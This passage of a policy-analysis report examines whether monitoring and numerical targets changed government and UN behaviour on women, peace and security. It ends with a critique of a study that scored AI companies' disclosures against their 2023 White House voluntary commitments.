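| The government had moved from yearly to two-yearly reports to Parliament | The government would "consider" yearly reports |

The government says it is withholding the baseline study because it "pertains to former government policies". This reason is weak, because ministers say in the same reply that they are still implementing the fifth plan. They also intend to use the study to demonstrate progress "where appropriate", so officials would choose when to quote figures that nobody outside government can check. The government also answered "Agree" on publishing a monitoring framework, but it says only that it is reviewing its current monitoring and that the defence ministry is considering how to record its activity better.

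The armed forces minister told MPs that shorter reporting cycles might mean staff spend their time gathering evidence instead of delivering. ActionAid UK, a charity, answered that previous governments had managed to report every year. GAPS wants yearly reports restored and supports a bill that would require them. The House of Lords has passed the bill, but the government had not backed it by the time the MPs reported.

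GAPS (2026) called the government's reply disappointing and asked for a timeline for the revised plan, whose publication date kept changing. In June 2025 the government intended to publish it in the run-up to the October anniversary of Resolution 1325. That December, the minister Chris Elmore told a parliamentary hearing that he hoped it would be published in spring 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). By May 2026 the government was promising only to publish it that year.

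The government was vague in the same way in October 2026 about a separate strategy on women and girls abroad, which it had published in May. An MP asked when it would complete the delivery plan and how it would report publicly. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026), that officials were putting monitoring arrangements in place, but gave no timetable.

So GAPS helped MPs get facts the government had not volunteered, including the existence of a finished baseline study. But nearly a year after the shadow report, the public still had neither the study nor the framework.

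### Australia's report cards

Australian campaigners graded the first year of their country's first national action plan. Four bodies ran the process: the umbrella group for aid charities, the Australian section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the national committee for UN Women, and a gender institute at the Australian National University. In April 2013 they invited officials to describe that year's work. The next day, people from civil society met without the officials and assessed each of the plan's 24 actions.

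The *Annual Civil-Society Report Card* (Annual Civil Society Dialogue on Women, Peace and Security, 2013) has four grades: extensive action, some action, no action and insufficient information. The top grade required all the responsible agencies to have "demonstrated and communicated" what they were doing, so a department that did good work but explained it badly could lose marks. The zeros Wang and colleagues gave AI companies are ambiguous in the same way, because they could reflect poor communication rather than poor work.

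The organisers said they could not tell whether thin presentations meant that departments had done nothing, had failed to coordinate or had communicated badly. They wrote that the meeting had not given them enough information for "complete shadow reporting". Workshop participants made 84 recommendations, nearly 40 percent of which were about accountability in some form.

The Annual Civil Society Dialogue on Women, Peace and Security published its *Second Annual Civil Society Report Card* (2014) after the government had released a progress report and the organisers had changed their method. About fourteen tables of roughly eight people each assessed the government's work in writing, and the organisers deliberately mixed officials and outsiders at every table. The report card shows the 2013 and 2014 grades side by side, but a better grade in 2014 could mean either that a department had done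 more or that its own staff had helped to grade it.

The 2014 card is most useful where participants questioned the official numbers. According to the government, 70.6 percent of the women it deployed on operations had received training on the WPS agenda, but only 50.7 percent of the men. Participants worried that departments were aiming the training mainly at women. The figures support only the narrower claim that a woman was more likely than a man to get the training. Women made up 18.2 percent of those deployed, so out of every 1,000 people there were about 128 trained women and 415 trained men, which means about three quarters of the people trained were men.

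Participants also asked whether the training worked. The government had listed the courses and counted the people who took them, so there was no way to tell whether anyone behaved differently on deployment. Participants suggested asking staff about this when they came home.

### Which recommendations the government took up

The organisers asked in 2013 for a stronger focus on the plan's effects on local women, and in 2014 for reviews that would analyse outcomes instead of listing outputs. Consultants made much the same case in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final Independent Review of the National Action Plan* (2018), after reading the report cards and interviewing 47 people from government and civil society. They found that the official data covered activities and included little baseline information, and that the progress reports were "weighty and largely inaccessible".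 They recommended that the next plan state specific outcomes, with indicators for each.

The government did this in its second plan, for 2021 to 2031, which it organised around four outcomes, with medium-term objectives and indicators. The path from a report card to a changed policy is unusually clear here, but the campaigners can't claim all the credit. The consultants also drew on published research and seven other countries' plans, and might have recommended an outcome-based plan without the report card.

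The change was also smaller than the new structure suggests. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australian National Action Plan on Women, Peace and Security 2021-2031 Progress Report* (2025) has a chapter for each outcome and an annex of indicator data. One set of indicators tracks the number and quality of programmes that support women in decision-making, and at least the number measures what Australia funds. Much of the chapter on peace processes describes such programmes. For instance, the department writes that a network of Pacific women mediators "directly influenced" a declaration by the region's leaders, but doesn't explain what the leaders changed as a result.

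Departments were slower to adopt another recommendation from 2013, that each publish its own plan for its share of the work. At that point only the Australian Civil-Military Centre, a small agency within the defence department, had one. A year later the defence department also had one, but the organisers were still waiting for plans from the foreign ministry, the federal police, the attorney-general's department and the prime minister's department. In 2018 the consultants again recommended plans for individual agencies.

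The campaigners made no progress on funding during the first plan. In 2013 they pointed out that only the Civil-Military Centre had funded it, and asked for a review of departmental budgets. In 2014 they found no financial information in the official progress report and asked departments to publish what they were committing. In 2018 the consultants listed dedicated financing among the next plan's needs. The 2025 progress report gives the cost of particular projects, such as $1.5 million for a fund that supports survivors of sexual violence, but has no chapter on the plan's total cost. Australia is not unusual, since budgets were also the weakest part of the plans that Hamilton and colleagues scored.

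Outside groups should also look at how easily a government can meet the objectives it sets itself. The consultants concluded overall that Australia's first plan had at least partially met all four of its objectives. But a government largely achieves two of these by publishing a plan, since they were to "articulate" Australia's commitment to Resolution 1325 and to set out a framework for the whole government.

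### Monitoring several countries at once

A national shadow report cannot show whether one government is doing better than another. From 2010, the Global Network of Women Peacebuilders, an international coalition of women's organisations, tried to make such comparisons possible. Groups in several countries collected data on a common set of indicators, and the network published the results in a series called *Women Count*.

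The design combines shared indicators, which allow comparison between countries, with researchers who know the country and can notice when an official figure is misleading. But access to records differs between countries. If the groups in one country find fewer women in the police than the groups in another, the difference may be real, or one government may have released better records. Shared indicators don't solve this problem unless the groups also report what each government refused to give them.

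### Who pays the monitors, and who lets them in

Governments often fund the people who check on them. The Civil-Military Centre and the government's Office for Women paid for the Australian meetings in 2013 and 2014. In the first report card, the organisers commended the Civil-Military Centre by name for having its own implementation plan and for supporting work that was other agencies' responsibility. The organisers disclosed the funding, and others could check the plan, but the agency that came out best had still helped fund the meetings that made the report card possible.

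GAPS has a similar conflict of interest. In its 2025 report, it praises Resourcing Change, a programme that gives flexible funding to women's groups in Nigeria, South Sudan and Yemen, and recommends it to the government as a proven model. GAPS members run the programme with government money, up to £4.8 million between September 2022 and March 2025, so they have an interest in its renewal. GAPS says that the programme belongs to its members, who probably know better than anyone whether it works.

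GAPS receives government money but still called the first two years of the plan "lacklustre". Funding is more likely to bias what monitors recommend than to stop them from criticising the government. Organisations that depend on grants will tend to conclude that the government should give more of them, and GAPS does propose a dedicated fund for the agenda. It may be right, but readers should want evidence from someone else for a recommendation like this.

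Confidential access to government may be a bigger problem than money. GAPS describes itself as a "critical friend" of the government, and its director attends a quarterly meeting of the departments that carry out the plan. GAPS has asked officials to send progress reports two weeks before each meeting and has offered to keep them confidential. The reports could help GAPS give better advice, but it could not publish what it learned from them about the government's record.

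Officials can also withdraw access at any time. The defence ministry left GAPS out when it wrote its 2024 guidance on human security, although it had invited the network to contribute to similar work before. Several contributors told the MPs' inquiry that departments had begun calling the quarterly meetings at short notice and stopped circulating updates beforehand. A network that criticises too sharply risks losing more access, but holding back to avoid this makes it less useful to the public.

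Some limits on access are justified. The British government does not routinely name the women's groups it funds in conflict zones, because publicity could expose them to reprisals. But that risk doesn't explain why GAPS was still asking in June 2026 for the total the government would spend on the agenda.

Shadow reports also take time to produce. The 2014 report card took a committee from four organisations a year. The Australian consultants recommended a budget for working with civil society, suggested that the government consider paying for a permanent secretariat, and wanted it to formally recognise the report cards as part of how it is held to account. These measures would give monitors time and a more secure right to information. They would also make monitors more dependent on the government they assess, unless the funding came with a guarantee that officials could not cut it after a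 bad report.

The women the plans are supposed to help have the least access. A consortium of 30 organisations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the British MPs that people there knew little about how the UK monitors and reports on its work. The Australian consultants had no time to visit any country the plan was meant to help, and interviewed only people in Australia. GAPS does draw on its members' teams and partners abroad, and it published case studies on five conflicts alongside its 2025 report. But a local group that has never heard of the reporting process has no obvious way to tell anyone in London or Canberra that the promised help never arrived.

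## Where did measurement change what states did, and where did it not?

Governments that write national action plans may be the ones that were already willing to act on Resolution 1325, which makes it hard to tell what the plans achieved. In an invented example, ten governments are keen and ten are indifferent. Each keen government raises the share of women in its army by four percentage points, with or without a plan, and the indifferent ones leave it unchanged. If eight of the keen governments and two of the indifferent ones write plans, women's share rises by an average of 3.2 points in states with plans and 0.8 points in states without. The plans appear to add 2.4 points, although they had no effect.

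One way round this is to compare how states changed after adopting a plan with how similar states without one changed over the same years. Another is to compare the results of a single organisation that set several targets at once but had more control over some results than others. The UN's own targets allow a rough version of the second comparison.

### What studies of the plans found

Three studies looked directly at what national action plans did, all in countries that had one. Inclusive Security's *From Global Promise to National Action* (Amling and O'Reilly 2016) covered the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Philippines, Serbia and Sierra Leone, using more than 200 interviews with people in government, the security services and civil society. In all four countries, officials and outside groups had developed the plan together, and this increased cooperation in places where they had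 little trust in each other.

Carrying out the plans went worse. All four governments struggled with political will, coordination, money and monitoring, and they often failed to extend the plans beyond the capital. The plans were also too rigid to adapt when Ebola broke out in Sierra Leone and election violence broke out in the Congo. The clearest benefit was that more people had a say in policy, but that finding depends on interviews, and people who have spent years on a plan have some reason to remember it as worthwhile.

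Basini and Ryan, who did fieldwork in Liberia and Sierra Leone, were more critical, arguing in 2016 that the plans had become an obstacle to meaningful local ownership of the resolution. The two studies can both be right, because a plan can bring officials and national campaigners together while leaving out everyone else.

*Women, Peace, and Security*, a 2026 article in *Development Policy Review*, compared Liberia, the Philippines, Norway and Iraq, using policy documents, official reports and figures from the WPS Index. It found that plans had advanced gender-sensitive policies in some places, but that a lack of dedicated funding and weak accountability held them back. Countries with strong political will, adequate funding and broad participation made significant progress.

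This sounds plausible, but the design can't establish it. Norway would score well on the index with or without a plan. Political will is also hard to observe separately from its results, because a researcher who sees a government carry out its plan will tend to conclude that it had the will.

### Women in peacekeeping uniforms

In 2018 the UN adopted a strategy with dated targets for the share of women among its peacekeeping soldiers and police. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) later checked the results in its *Evaluation of Women's Participation in the Uniformed Components of United Nations Peacekeeping* (2026). OIOS analysed deployment records, visited three missions and surveyed nearly 400 people, almost all of them women in uniform.

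The table gives women's share of each category in percent. The 2018 figures come from OIOS and the United Nations' *Uniformed Gender Parity Strategy 2018–2028*. The 2028 targets come from *Women in Multilateral Peace Operations in 2025* (2025), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Category | Who selects the people | 2018 | September 2025 | 2025 target | 2028 target |
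|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual police officers | The UN, from candidates states nominate | 22 | 31 | 25 | 30 |
| Military observers and staff officers | The UN, from candidates states nominate | 12 | 24 | 22 | 25 |
| Formed police units | The state, which sends a whole unit | 8 | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| Troops | The state, which sends a whole unit | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |

Justice and corrections officers, whom the UN also recruits individually, reached 38 percent against a 2025 target of 30 percent. Troops were the only category to miss their target.

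Women's share of military personnel was already growing before 2018, but more slowly. SIPRI figures in the World Economic Forum's *We need to understand more about the role of women as peacekeepers* (2018) show that it rose from 1.9 percent in 2008 to 3.9 percent in 2017, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. It then rose about 0.6 points a year, to 8.8 percent in June 2025. Women's share of the police stayed near 10 percent from 2011 to 2017, even though the Security Council passed resolutions in 2013 and 2015 calling for more women in uniform. After 2018 it rose in both kinds of police deployment.

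This is some of the best evidence in the WPS record that targets changed conduct, because it includes a trend from before the targets existed. However, the UN introduced training, recruitment drives and better facilities alongside the targets, and donors began paying governments to remove obstacles to recruiting women. The figures can't separate the effect of the targets from the effect of this help.

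The rise in women's share of uniformed peacekeepers also overstates the UN's progress a little. Their share more than doubled, from less than 5 percent in 2018 to more than 10 percent in 2025, but their number rose by only 42 percent, from 4,320 to 6,153. The share rose faster because the total force shrank. These figures imply that it fell from at least 86,400 to at most about 61,500. Even if the number of women had stayed at 4,320, their share would have risen to at least 7 percent.

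The strategy assumed that missions would stay large and planned for 4,945 women among the troops by 2020. In June 2025 there were about 4,850 women among all UN military personnel, including observers and staff officers.

### Did the UN do better where it made the choice?

OIOS found that the categories that met their targets were those where the UN had more influence over selection. For individual posts, governments nominate candidates and the UN assesses them, so the UN could change its own procedures. It trained women before the assessments, required a minimum share of women among police candidates, and built lists of women who were ready to deploy.

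Governments usually send troops from their existing armies, so if an army has few women, the UN has few women to choose from. Representatives of contributing countries told OIOS that it can take 15 to 20 years to rise to an operational or senior role in a national force, so even a sincere government can't produce many female commanders by the next deadline. Women's participation is only one of several criteria the UN uses to choose which military units to accept.

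The figures only partly support this explanation. Women's share of individually deployed personnel as a whole rose by 11 percentage points, from 16 to 27 percent, while their share of troops rose by only four, from 4 to 8 percent. But the troops' share doubled, which was a larger gain relative to where it started. The troops' failure also partly reflects a harder target, since they had to triple their 2018 share by 2025, while individual police had to gain only three points.

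Formed police units are also hard to explain on OIOS's account. Governments send them as whole units, as they do troops, yet women's share more than doubled and passed the target. Rwanda and Senegal supplied 53 percent of the women in these units in 2025. A couple of determined governments can therefore meet a worldwide target for everyone else, and the UN would lose much of the gain if they withdrew their units.

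The UN's target for women among individual police officers did not keep raising their share after the UN met it. Global Issues' *More uniformed women in peace operations, ‘key priority’* (2021) reported that the share rose from 22.3 percent in 2018 to 30.4 percent in 2021, which met the 2028 target seven years early. According to SIPRI, it has stayed between 30 and 32 percent since. The UN may have moved its effort to categories that were still behind, or it may have run out of candidates.

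### Money, penalties and what the targets leave out

Mission leaders faced no clear consequences for missing their targets. OIOS found that gaps did not consistently lead to corrective action and that accountability depended largely on the individual leader. The Department of Peace Operations has agreed to keep a list of follow-up actions and to ask missions to report on them each year, but it did not announce any penalties.

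Governments had more to gain than to lose from working with the Elsie Initiative Fund, which pays for studies of why women are not joining and for changes in response. Donors finance the fund and UN Women hosts it. It has supported 33 security institutions in 21 countries since 2019, according to UN Women Australia's *Gender equality in peacekeeping*. In Ghana it helped build two women-only barracks, and the army sent a unit with 20 percent women to the mission in Lebanon, more than in earlier rotations. Senegal adopted a gender policy for its forces, and the share of women among its gendarmes rose from 4.25 to 6.34 percent.

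The Senegalese figure is useful because it covers a national force, not only the people Senegal lent to the UN. But OIOS presents these countries as examples of success and gives no figures for similar countries that got no money. The funding is also precarious, since 86 percent of the UN headquarters budget for the strategy, about $2.4 million in 2025, came from outside the regular budgets.

Targets for women's share also don't measure what women do once deployed. OIOS found no consistent data on this across missions. Some women with operational training worked in administrative or medical jobs, and women were more often in roles that involved meeting local people than in planning or command. OIOS recommended that the department collect the missing data, and the department promised to do so by March 2027.

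Official claims about leadership need checking too. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *From Commitment to Impact* (2026) lists gender parity in police and corrections leadership as an achievement. But SIPRI found that on 1 October 2025 only one of the five chief police officers in UN peace operations was a woman. The department may be counting a wider group of leaders or later appointments, but it doesn't define "leadership".

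There is some evidence that more women peacekeepers meant better protection. People living near the missions told OIOS that they found mixed patrols more approachable, and that women were more willing to tell female peacekeepers about sexual violence. In South Sudan, patrols that included many women learned of threats, which helped the mission prevent the abduction of 96 girls. These accounts are credible, but OIOS did not compare areas that had mixed patrols with similar areas that had all-male patrols.

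### Targets that did less

A numerical target and a deadline are not enough to ensure that governments meet a commitment. In 2023, EU governments agreed that women should make up at least 40 percent of staff in the EU's civilian crisis missions by 2025. SIPRI found that by mid-2025 only one of the twelve missions had reached that target. The EU did not finish updating its plan for reaching it until the end of 2024, which left a few months to carry the plan out.

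It is also not enough for an organisation to control its own appointments. The UN hires much of its civilian mission staff itself, but it has made less progress with these posts than with soldiers, over whom it has less power. Since 2017 it has aimed for equal numbers of women and men, which it defines as 47 to 53 percent. In 2025 only one peace operation had at least 47 percent women. Women's share changed by less than a percentage point that year, both in peacekeeping operations and in the UN's political missions.

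*Women in Multilateral Peace Operations in 2026* (Pfeifer Cruz and Wiktorsson, 2026) reported gains in some categories and setbacks in others over the year to October 2026, with many targets still far off.

### A fund that turns projects down

The UN Peacebuilding Fund pays for projects to prevent conflict or help countries recover from it. In 2009 it introduced a gender marker, which scores each project from 0 (not expected to contribute to gender equality) to 3 (gender equality is the main aim). The UN Secretary-General had set a goal of spending at least 15 percent of peacebuilding money on gender equality and women's empowerment. The UN Peacebuilding Fund (2025) says that in 2015 it became the first UN fund for peace work to meet this goal.

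The Fund then raised its target to 30 percent and, from 2017, rejected any project that scored 0. Every project must now set aside at least 15 percent of its budget for gender equality, so the Fund will meet its original goal as long as it follows its own rule. In 2025 the share was 38 percent, or about $47 million of the $124 million the Fund approved, according to the United Nations' *Peacebuilding Fund* (2026). It was the ninth year in a row above 30 percent.

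The Fund could do this because it decides on each project and can refuse the money. An applicant who ignores gender equality learns of the problem before the project begins, while it can still be changed. By contrast, the British and Australian shadow reports came out after ministers had made their decisions.

The Fund also aims to give 25 percent of its money to projects that focus mainly on women or young people. In October 2025 it said it had exceeded this target every year since setting it, but the figure for 2025 as a whole was 19 percent. The UN says this was because fewer countries asked for such projects. Although the Fund can require every project to have a budget for women, it can't make governments propose projects that focus on them.

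The 38 percent figure is limited because it describes planned budgets, not what people spent or achieved. Some applicants may also relabel work they would have done anyway, because they know a low score could lose them the grant. And women's organisations could lose money while the Fund still met its percentage target, because the Fund's total can shrink. Donors gave it $170.8 million in 2022 and $132.3 million in 2025.

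Some projects report changes that outsiders could check. In southern Chad, the Fund supported an early-warning network that links farmers and herders to local peace committees. Women make up 48 percent of the network's 256 members, while their share in local conflict management had been 0.6 percent. That is a large increase from a clear baseline, but it doesn't show how much influence the women have or whether violence fell.

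### Who sits at the peace table

Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in October 2026 that women made up 5 percent of negotiators across 57 peace processes in 2025 (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for efforts to carry forward women, peace and security* (2026)). In 2024 the share was 7 percent, and nearly nine in ten negotiating tracks had no women negotiators, according to the United Nations' *Women still largely excluded from peace processes*. UN officials have counted women at peace talks for years and report the results to the Council, but the numbers remain very low.

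These figures do not establish that women's share has collapsed from a better past. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Including Women at the Peace Table Produces Better Outcomes* puts the share at 13 percent between 1992 and 2019, but it covers only major peace processes, so its figure is not directly comparable with the UN's. The drop from 7 to 5 percent is small enough that a change in which wars had talks could explain it.

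Governments and armed groups choose their own delegations, and many armed groups have never promised to include women. The UN can urge them to, but an envoy who is trying to stop the fighting will rarely send a delegation home because it is all male. Organisations and governments that appoint mediators have a freer choice. Women were 14 percent of mediators in 2024, twice their share of negotiators but still very low for posts that supporters of Resolution 1325 often fill themselves.

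### What peace agreements say about women

The text of peace agreements changed more than the delegations did, but much of that change later reversed. George and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of agreements had provisions on women or gender in 1990, almost 50 percent in 2013 and just under 30 percent in 2023. The share was 31 percent (11 of 36 agreements) in 2024, according to PeaceRep, the research programme which produces the data. Guterres put the share at less than a fifth for 2025.

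There are so few agreements each year that a single set of talks can noticeably change the percentage. The 11 agreements in 2024 came from only four peace processes, in Colombia, South Sudan and Sudan. The 2013 peak coincided with major talks in the Central African Republic, Sudan and the Philippines. Any one year's percentage therefore means little, though a fall from nearly half to under a fifth is too large to dismiss.

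George and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred partly because the UN now mediates fewer conflicts. Agreements are more likely to mention women when the UN or other international bodies take part, and governments such as Qatar and Kenya have taken over some of the UN's role. If this is right, the earlier rise may have reflected what UN mediators asked for more than what the warring parties wanted. Researchers kept publishing the figures throughout the decline, so measurement alone did not preserve the gains.

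An agreement can also mention women without giving them power. Sudan's 2020 Juba agreement set quotas for women in the transitional government, but women still reported that the parties excluded them from talks. George and colleagues cite research linking gender provisions to more political and economic participation by women afterwards. But as with national plans, women's groups may already have been strong in the countries that agreed to such provisions.

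The Security Council has full control over the mandates it writes for peacekeeping missions. George and colleagues found that all eight current mandates they examined mention sexual or gender-based violence and women's participation. Only four provide for specialist advisers on gender or the protection of women, and only three require reporting on gender. Even though the Council passed Resolution 1325, it seems to find it easier to mention women than to require evidence of what was done for them.

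### Money for women's organisations

Donor governments decide where their aid goes, so they can't blame warring parties for how little reaches women's organisations. Women’s Agenda's *9 in 10 peace processes exclude women, as conflict rate increases* reports that such organisations in conflict zones received 0.4 percent of aid. In 2026 the UN found that 40 percent of women's organisations in places in crisis expected to close, temporarily or permanently, within a year for lack of funding (Global Issues, *Women and girls’ share of civilian war deaths doubles since 2021*, 2026).

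A donor can publish a national action plan and cut its grants to these groups in the same year. Most governments, unlike the Peacebuilding Fund, have no rule that would stop an aid budget because it contains too little for women. Unlike peacekeeping posts, the money comes from dozens of governments, none of which is responsible for the total. Guterres asked them in October 2026 to restore the funding urgently, but he could not compel them.

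### Colombia and the effect of bad grades

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement has been monitored more carefully. The government and the FARC rebels gave the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, a formal role in tracking its implementation. The institute's researchers divided the agreement into 578 commitments and rate how far the parties have carried out each one. They have repeatedly found that commitments on gender lag behind the rest.

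This is a stronger comparison than one between countries, because the government, war and monitor are the same for every commitment. A general shortage of money or political will should slow every commitment, so something else must also be holding back the ones on gender. They may be harder to carry out, or matter less to the people in charge. But the institute monitors all 578 commitments, so the comparison can't show whether monitoring sped any of them up.

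Lawyers have made some progress in another way. With support from UN Women, civil society groups took cases to the special court that the agreement created, where 624 women who had survived sexual violence gained representation. The Peacebuilding Fund helped pay for this work.

The evidence that grades themselves can change what states do comes from outside the WPS agenda. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. They followed countries over time and found that governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime when the report covered them, and more likely still when the department put them on a watch list.

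Kelley and Simmons interpret this as social pressure, and their study is better designed than those of national action plans. But the United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier, so it is hard to tell how much governments were responding to the shame of a bad grade and how much to the fear of losing money. Passing a law is also an output, and a government can pass one without prosecuting many traffickers. A network like GAPS has neither the State Department's reach nor its budget, so one shouldn't expect a shadow report to have the same effect.

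### When measurement worked, and how good the evidence is

Measurement had the most effect where the organisation that set a target could also reject proposals that fell short. The Peacebuilding Fund provides fairly strong evidence for this, because it met the target it could impose on every project and missed the one that depended on what countries requested. The individual peacekeeping posts provide weaker evidence, because their targets were also easier to reach. UN civilian hiring and donors' aid budgets show that power over the result doesn't help much unless somebody uses it.

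Setting a separate numerical target for each category, with a date, probably helps as well. The police figures had been flat for six years before the UN introduced its targets, and rose soon afterwards. This evidence is moderate at best, because training and money came with the targets, and the EU's 40 percent target failed even though it also had a number and a date.

The case for helping states with the costs is plausible but weakly supported. Barracks, equipment and training remove real obstacles, and the results in Ghana and Senegal are encouraging. To know whether the money produced those results, researchers would need to compare countries that received it with similar countries that applied but did not receive it.

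Whether a target needs a penalty is less clear. Mission leaders faced no defined consequences, yet four of the five categories of uniformed personnel met their 2025 targets. But troops, by far the largest category, missed theirs by about 2,070 women, according to an OIOS estimate. A penalty may matter most when the change is hard for the state to make.

None of these cases shows that measurement made war less dangerous for women. Women and girls were one in four of the more than 37,000 civilians killed in armed conflict in 2025, twice their share in 2021. The UN verified 9,788 cases of conflict-related sexual violence in 2025, more than double the figure for 2024. Better detection could explain some of that increase, and we can't know how much worse things would have been without Resolution 1325. But the successes were in staffing and project budgets, which organisations could change without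 the consent of the people fighting.

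## Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

AI companies can test their own models and guard their own files without anyone else's consent, so the promises they made to the White House starting in July 2023 should have been easier to keep than a promise to bring women into peace talks. The White House set up no way to check these promises, so Wang and colleagues checked them from outside. They scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by 31 December 2024 and found that the average company had documented a little over half of what they looked for.

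Wang and colleagues published the study in October 2025 and describe it as a one-off analysis, not a regular index. The scores therefore show what companies disclosed in 2024 about models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies have since replaced.

### How eight commitments became 30 questions

The White House set out the commitments in three pages and did not say what would count as keeping any of them. Wang and colleagues turned verbatim phrases from the document into yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. They preferred yes or no to a finer scale because it leaves scorers less room for judgement, though they concede that it loses detail.

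For example, four indicators measure the seventh commitment, a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, support safety research, improve privacy and protect children.

| Indicator | Evidence a company needed | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety team | A team of that name, with the resources or authority to deal with risks | 2 of 16 |
| Advances AI safety research | Research or tools for building safeguards and testing safety | 12 |
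| Advances privacy | Work on privacy risks in what the model generates or in how the company stores user data | 10 |
| Protects children | A partnership against child sexual abuse material, or tools to prevent such misuse | 11 |

Google got the first point because its trust and safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection got it because its team may block malicious users. OpenAI did not, because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, although it had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic did not either, even though it describes safety as a central aim of the whole company. These scores follow the White House's wording closely, but few people would conclude from them that Inflection took safety more seriously than Anthropic.

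The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and safety frameworks. They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more evidence on each company for every indicator, and read the documents it found. They left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

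It also means a company could get a point for a helpful statement while doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end encryption prevents anyone from detecting such abuse on Meta's platforms, but they gave credit for constructive steps anyway to treat every company alike.

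Two of the four researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each of the 30 indicators, or 480 scores apiece, and gave a source and a quotation for every score. Where the two disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a score.

### Which companies scored highest

The table follows the researchers' full grid of scores.

| Points out of 30 | Percent | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.3 | OpenAI |
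| 24 | 80.0 | Anthropic |
| 23 | 76.7 | Google |
| 22 | 73.3 | Microsoft |
| 20 | 66.7 | Amazon, Meta |
| 16 | 53.3 | IBM |
| 15 | 50.0 | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 14 | 46.7 | Palantir |
| 13 | 43.3 | Cohere |
| 12 | 40.0 | Scale AI |
| 11 | 36.7 | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 4 | 13.3 | Apple |

Apple had the least time to comply, since it signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. The other companies had at least 15 months.

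The six highest scorers are the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September. But the two groups largely overlap, because six of the seven early signatories were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored lower than the average September signatory, which gives no reason to think that signing early made a difference by itself, though one company is too few to settle the question.

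Forum membership also earned companies points directly. Companies could score on one indicator by sharing safety information with other companies and on another by belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks, and Forum members got points on both. Miller and colleagues' figures on civil society and national action plans had a similar overlap. The overlap has little effect here, since leaving out both indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members from 34 percentage points to 30.

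The rest of the gap could have several causes, and the scores don't show which matters most. The Forum has published guidance partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Its members also build some of the most powerful models, which were the White House's main concern, and they have more tests to write about than a company like Adobe.

### Which promises companies documented best

The first column of percentages below covers all 16 companies. The second covers only the seven original signatories and is calculated from the same grid.

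| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 | First seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64 | 76 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55 | 71 |
| Sharing safety information | 4 | 53 | 75 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 | 57 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 | 43 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34 | 71 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23 | 38 |

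Some of these averages combine indicators with very different scores. All 16 companies had joined an information-sharing forum, a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Seven companies documented internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk on the White House's list. Google did not get credit for full coverage because it did not describe tests of how its model interacts with other systems and tools.

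Commitments with more indicators count more toward the overall scores. Public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, although nothing in the White House document suggests that it should. If each commitment counts equally, the average company scores 49 percent and Microsoft moves ahead of Google, while OpenAI stays first and Apple last.

### Points for products a company does not make

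Marking AI-generated content has the highest average score partly because eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them the full four points. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, so this would still be the best-documented commitment without the automatic points.

The effect on individual companies can be large. Inflection scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7 percent, but four of those points were automatic because the indicators did not apply to it. Without those indicators, it scores 7 out of 26, or 26.9 percent. Adobe has the same published score as Inflection, but it makes an image generator and earned its four points on those indicators by attaching records of origin to the images.

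Palantir benefited even more. The researchers did not consider it a developer of advanced models, so in the full grid it also gets three automatic points for protecting model weights. Seven of its 14 points are for indicators that did not apply to it. Without those indicators, its score falls from 46.7 percent to 30.4 percent (7 out of 23). Anthropic's score falls less, from 80.0 to 76.9 percent, which puts it level with Google.

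Across all companies, at least 36 of the 256 points were automatic. Removing them lowers the overall average only slightly, from 53 to just under 50 percent, but widens the gap between Forum members and the rest to about 40 percentage points, because companies outside the Forum received most of the automatic points. A better rule would be to leave indicators that don't apply to a company out of its score and to disclose which ones were left out.

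### Which average is right?

The average score in Wang and colleagues' study differs between versions. It is 52 percent in the abstract on the conference website, 53 percent in the preprint abstract, and 54 percent in the abstract of the printed paper.

The full grid supports 53 percent:

256 points ÷ 480 pairs × 100 = 53.3

However, the company scores listed in the text add up to 252 points, or 52.5 percent. The list and the grid differ on two companies. Palantir has 11 points in the list and 14 in the grid, and Scale AI has 11 and 12. Scale AI's extra point is for sharing safety information with other companies, but the researchers explicitly deny it that point in their detailed notes. A second grid in the full version adds up to 251 points, or 52.3 percent, which may be where the 52 came from. None of these totals produces 54 percent.

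The average for model weight security is sometimes given as 17 percent and sometimes as 22.9 percent, depending on whether it includes Palantir's three automatic points. With 16 companies and three indicators, 48 points were available. The other companies earned eight, or 16.7 percent. Adding Palantir's three makes 11, or 22.9 percent.

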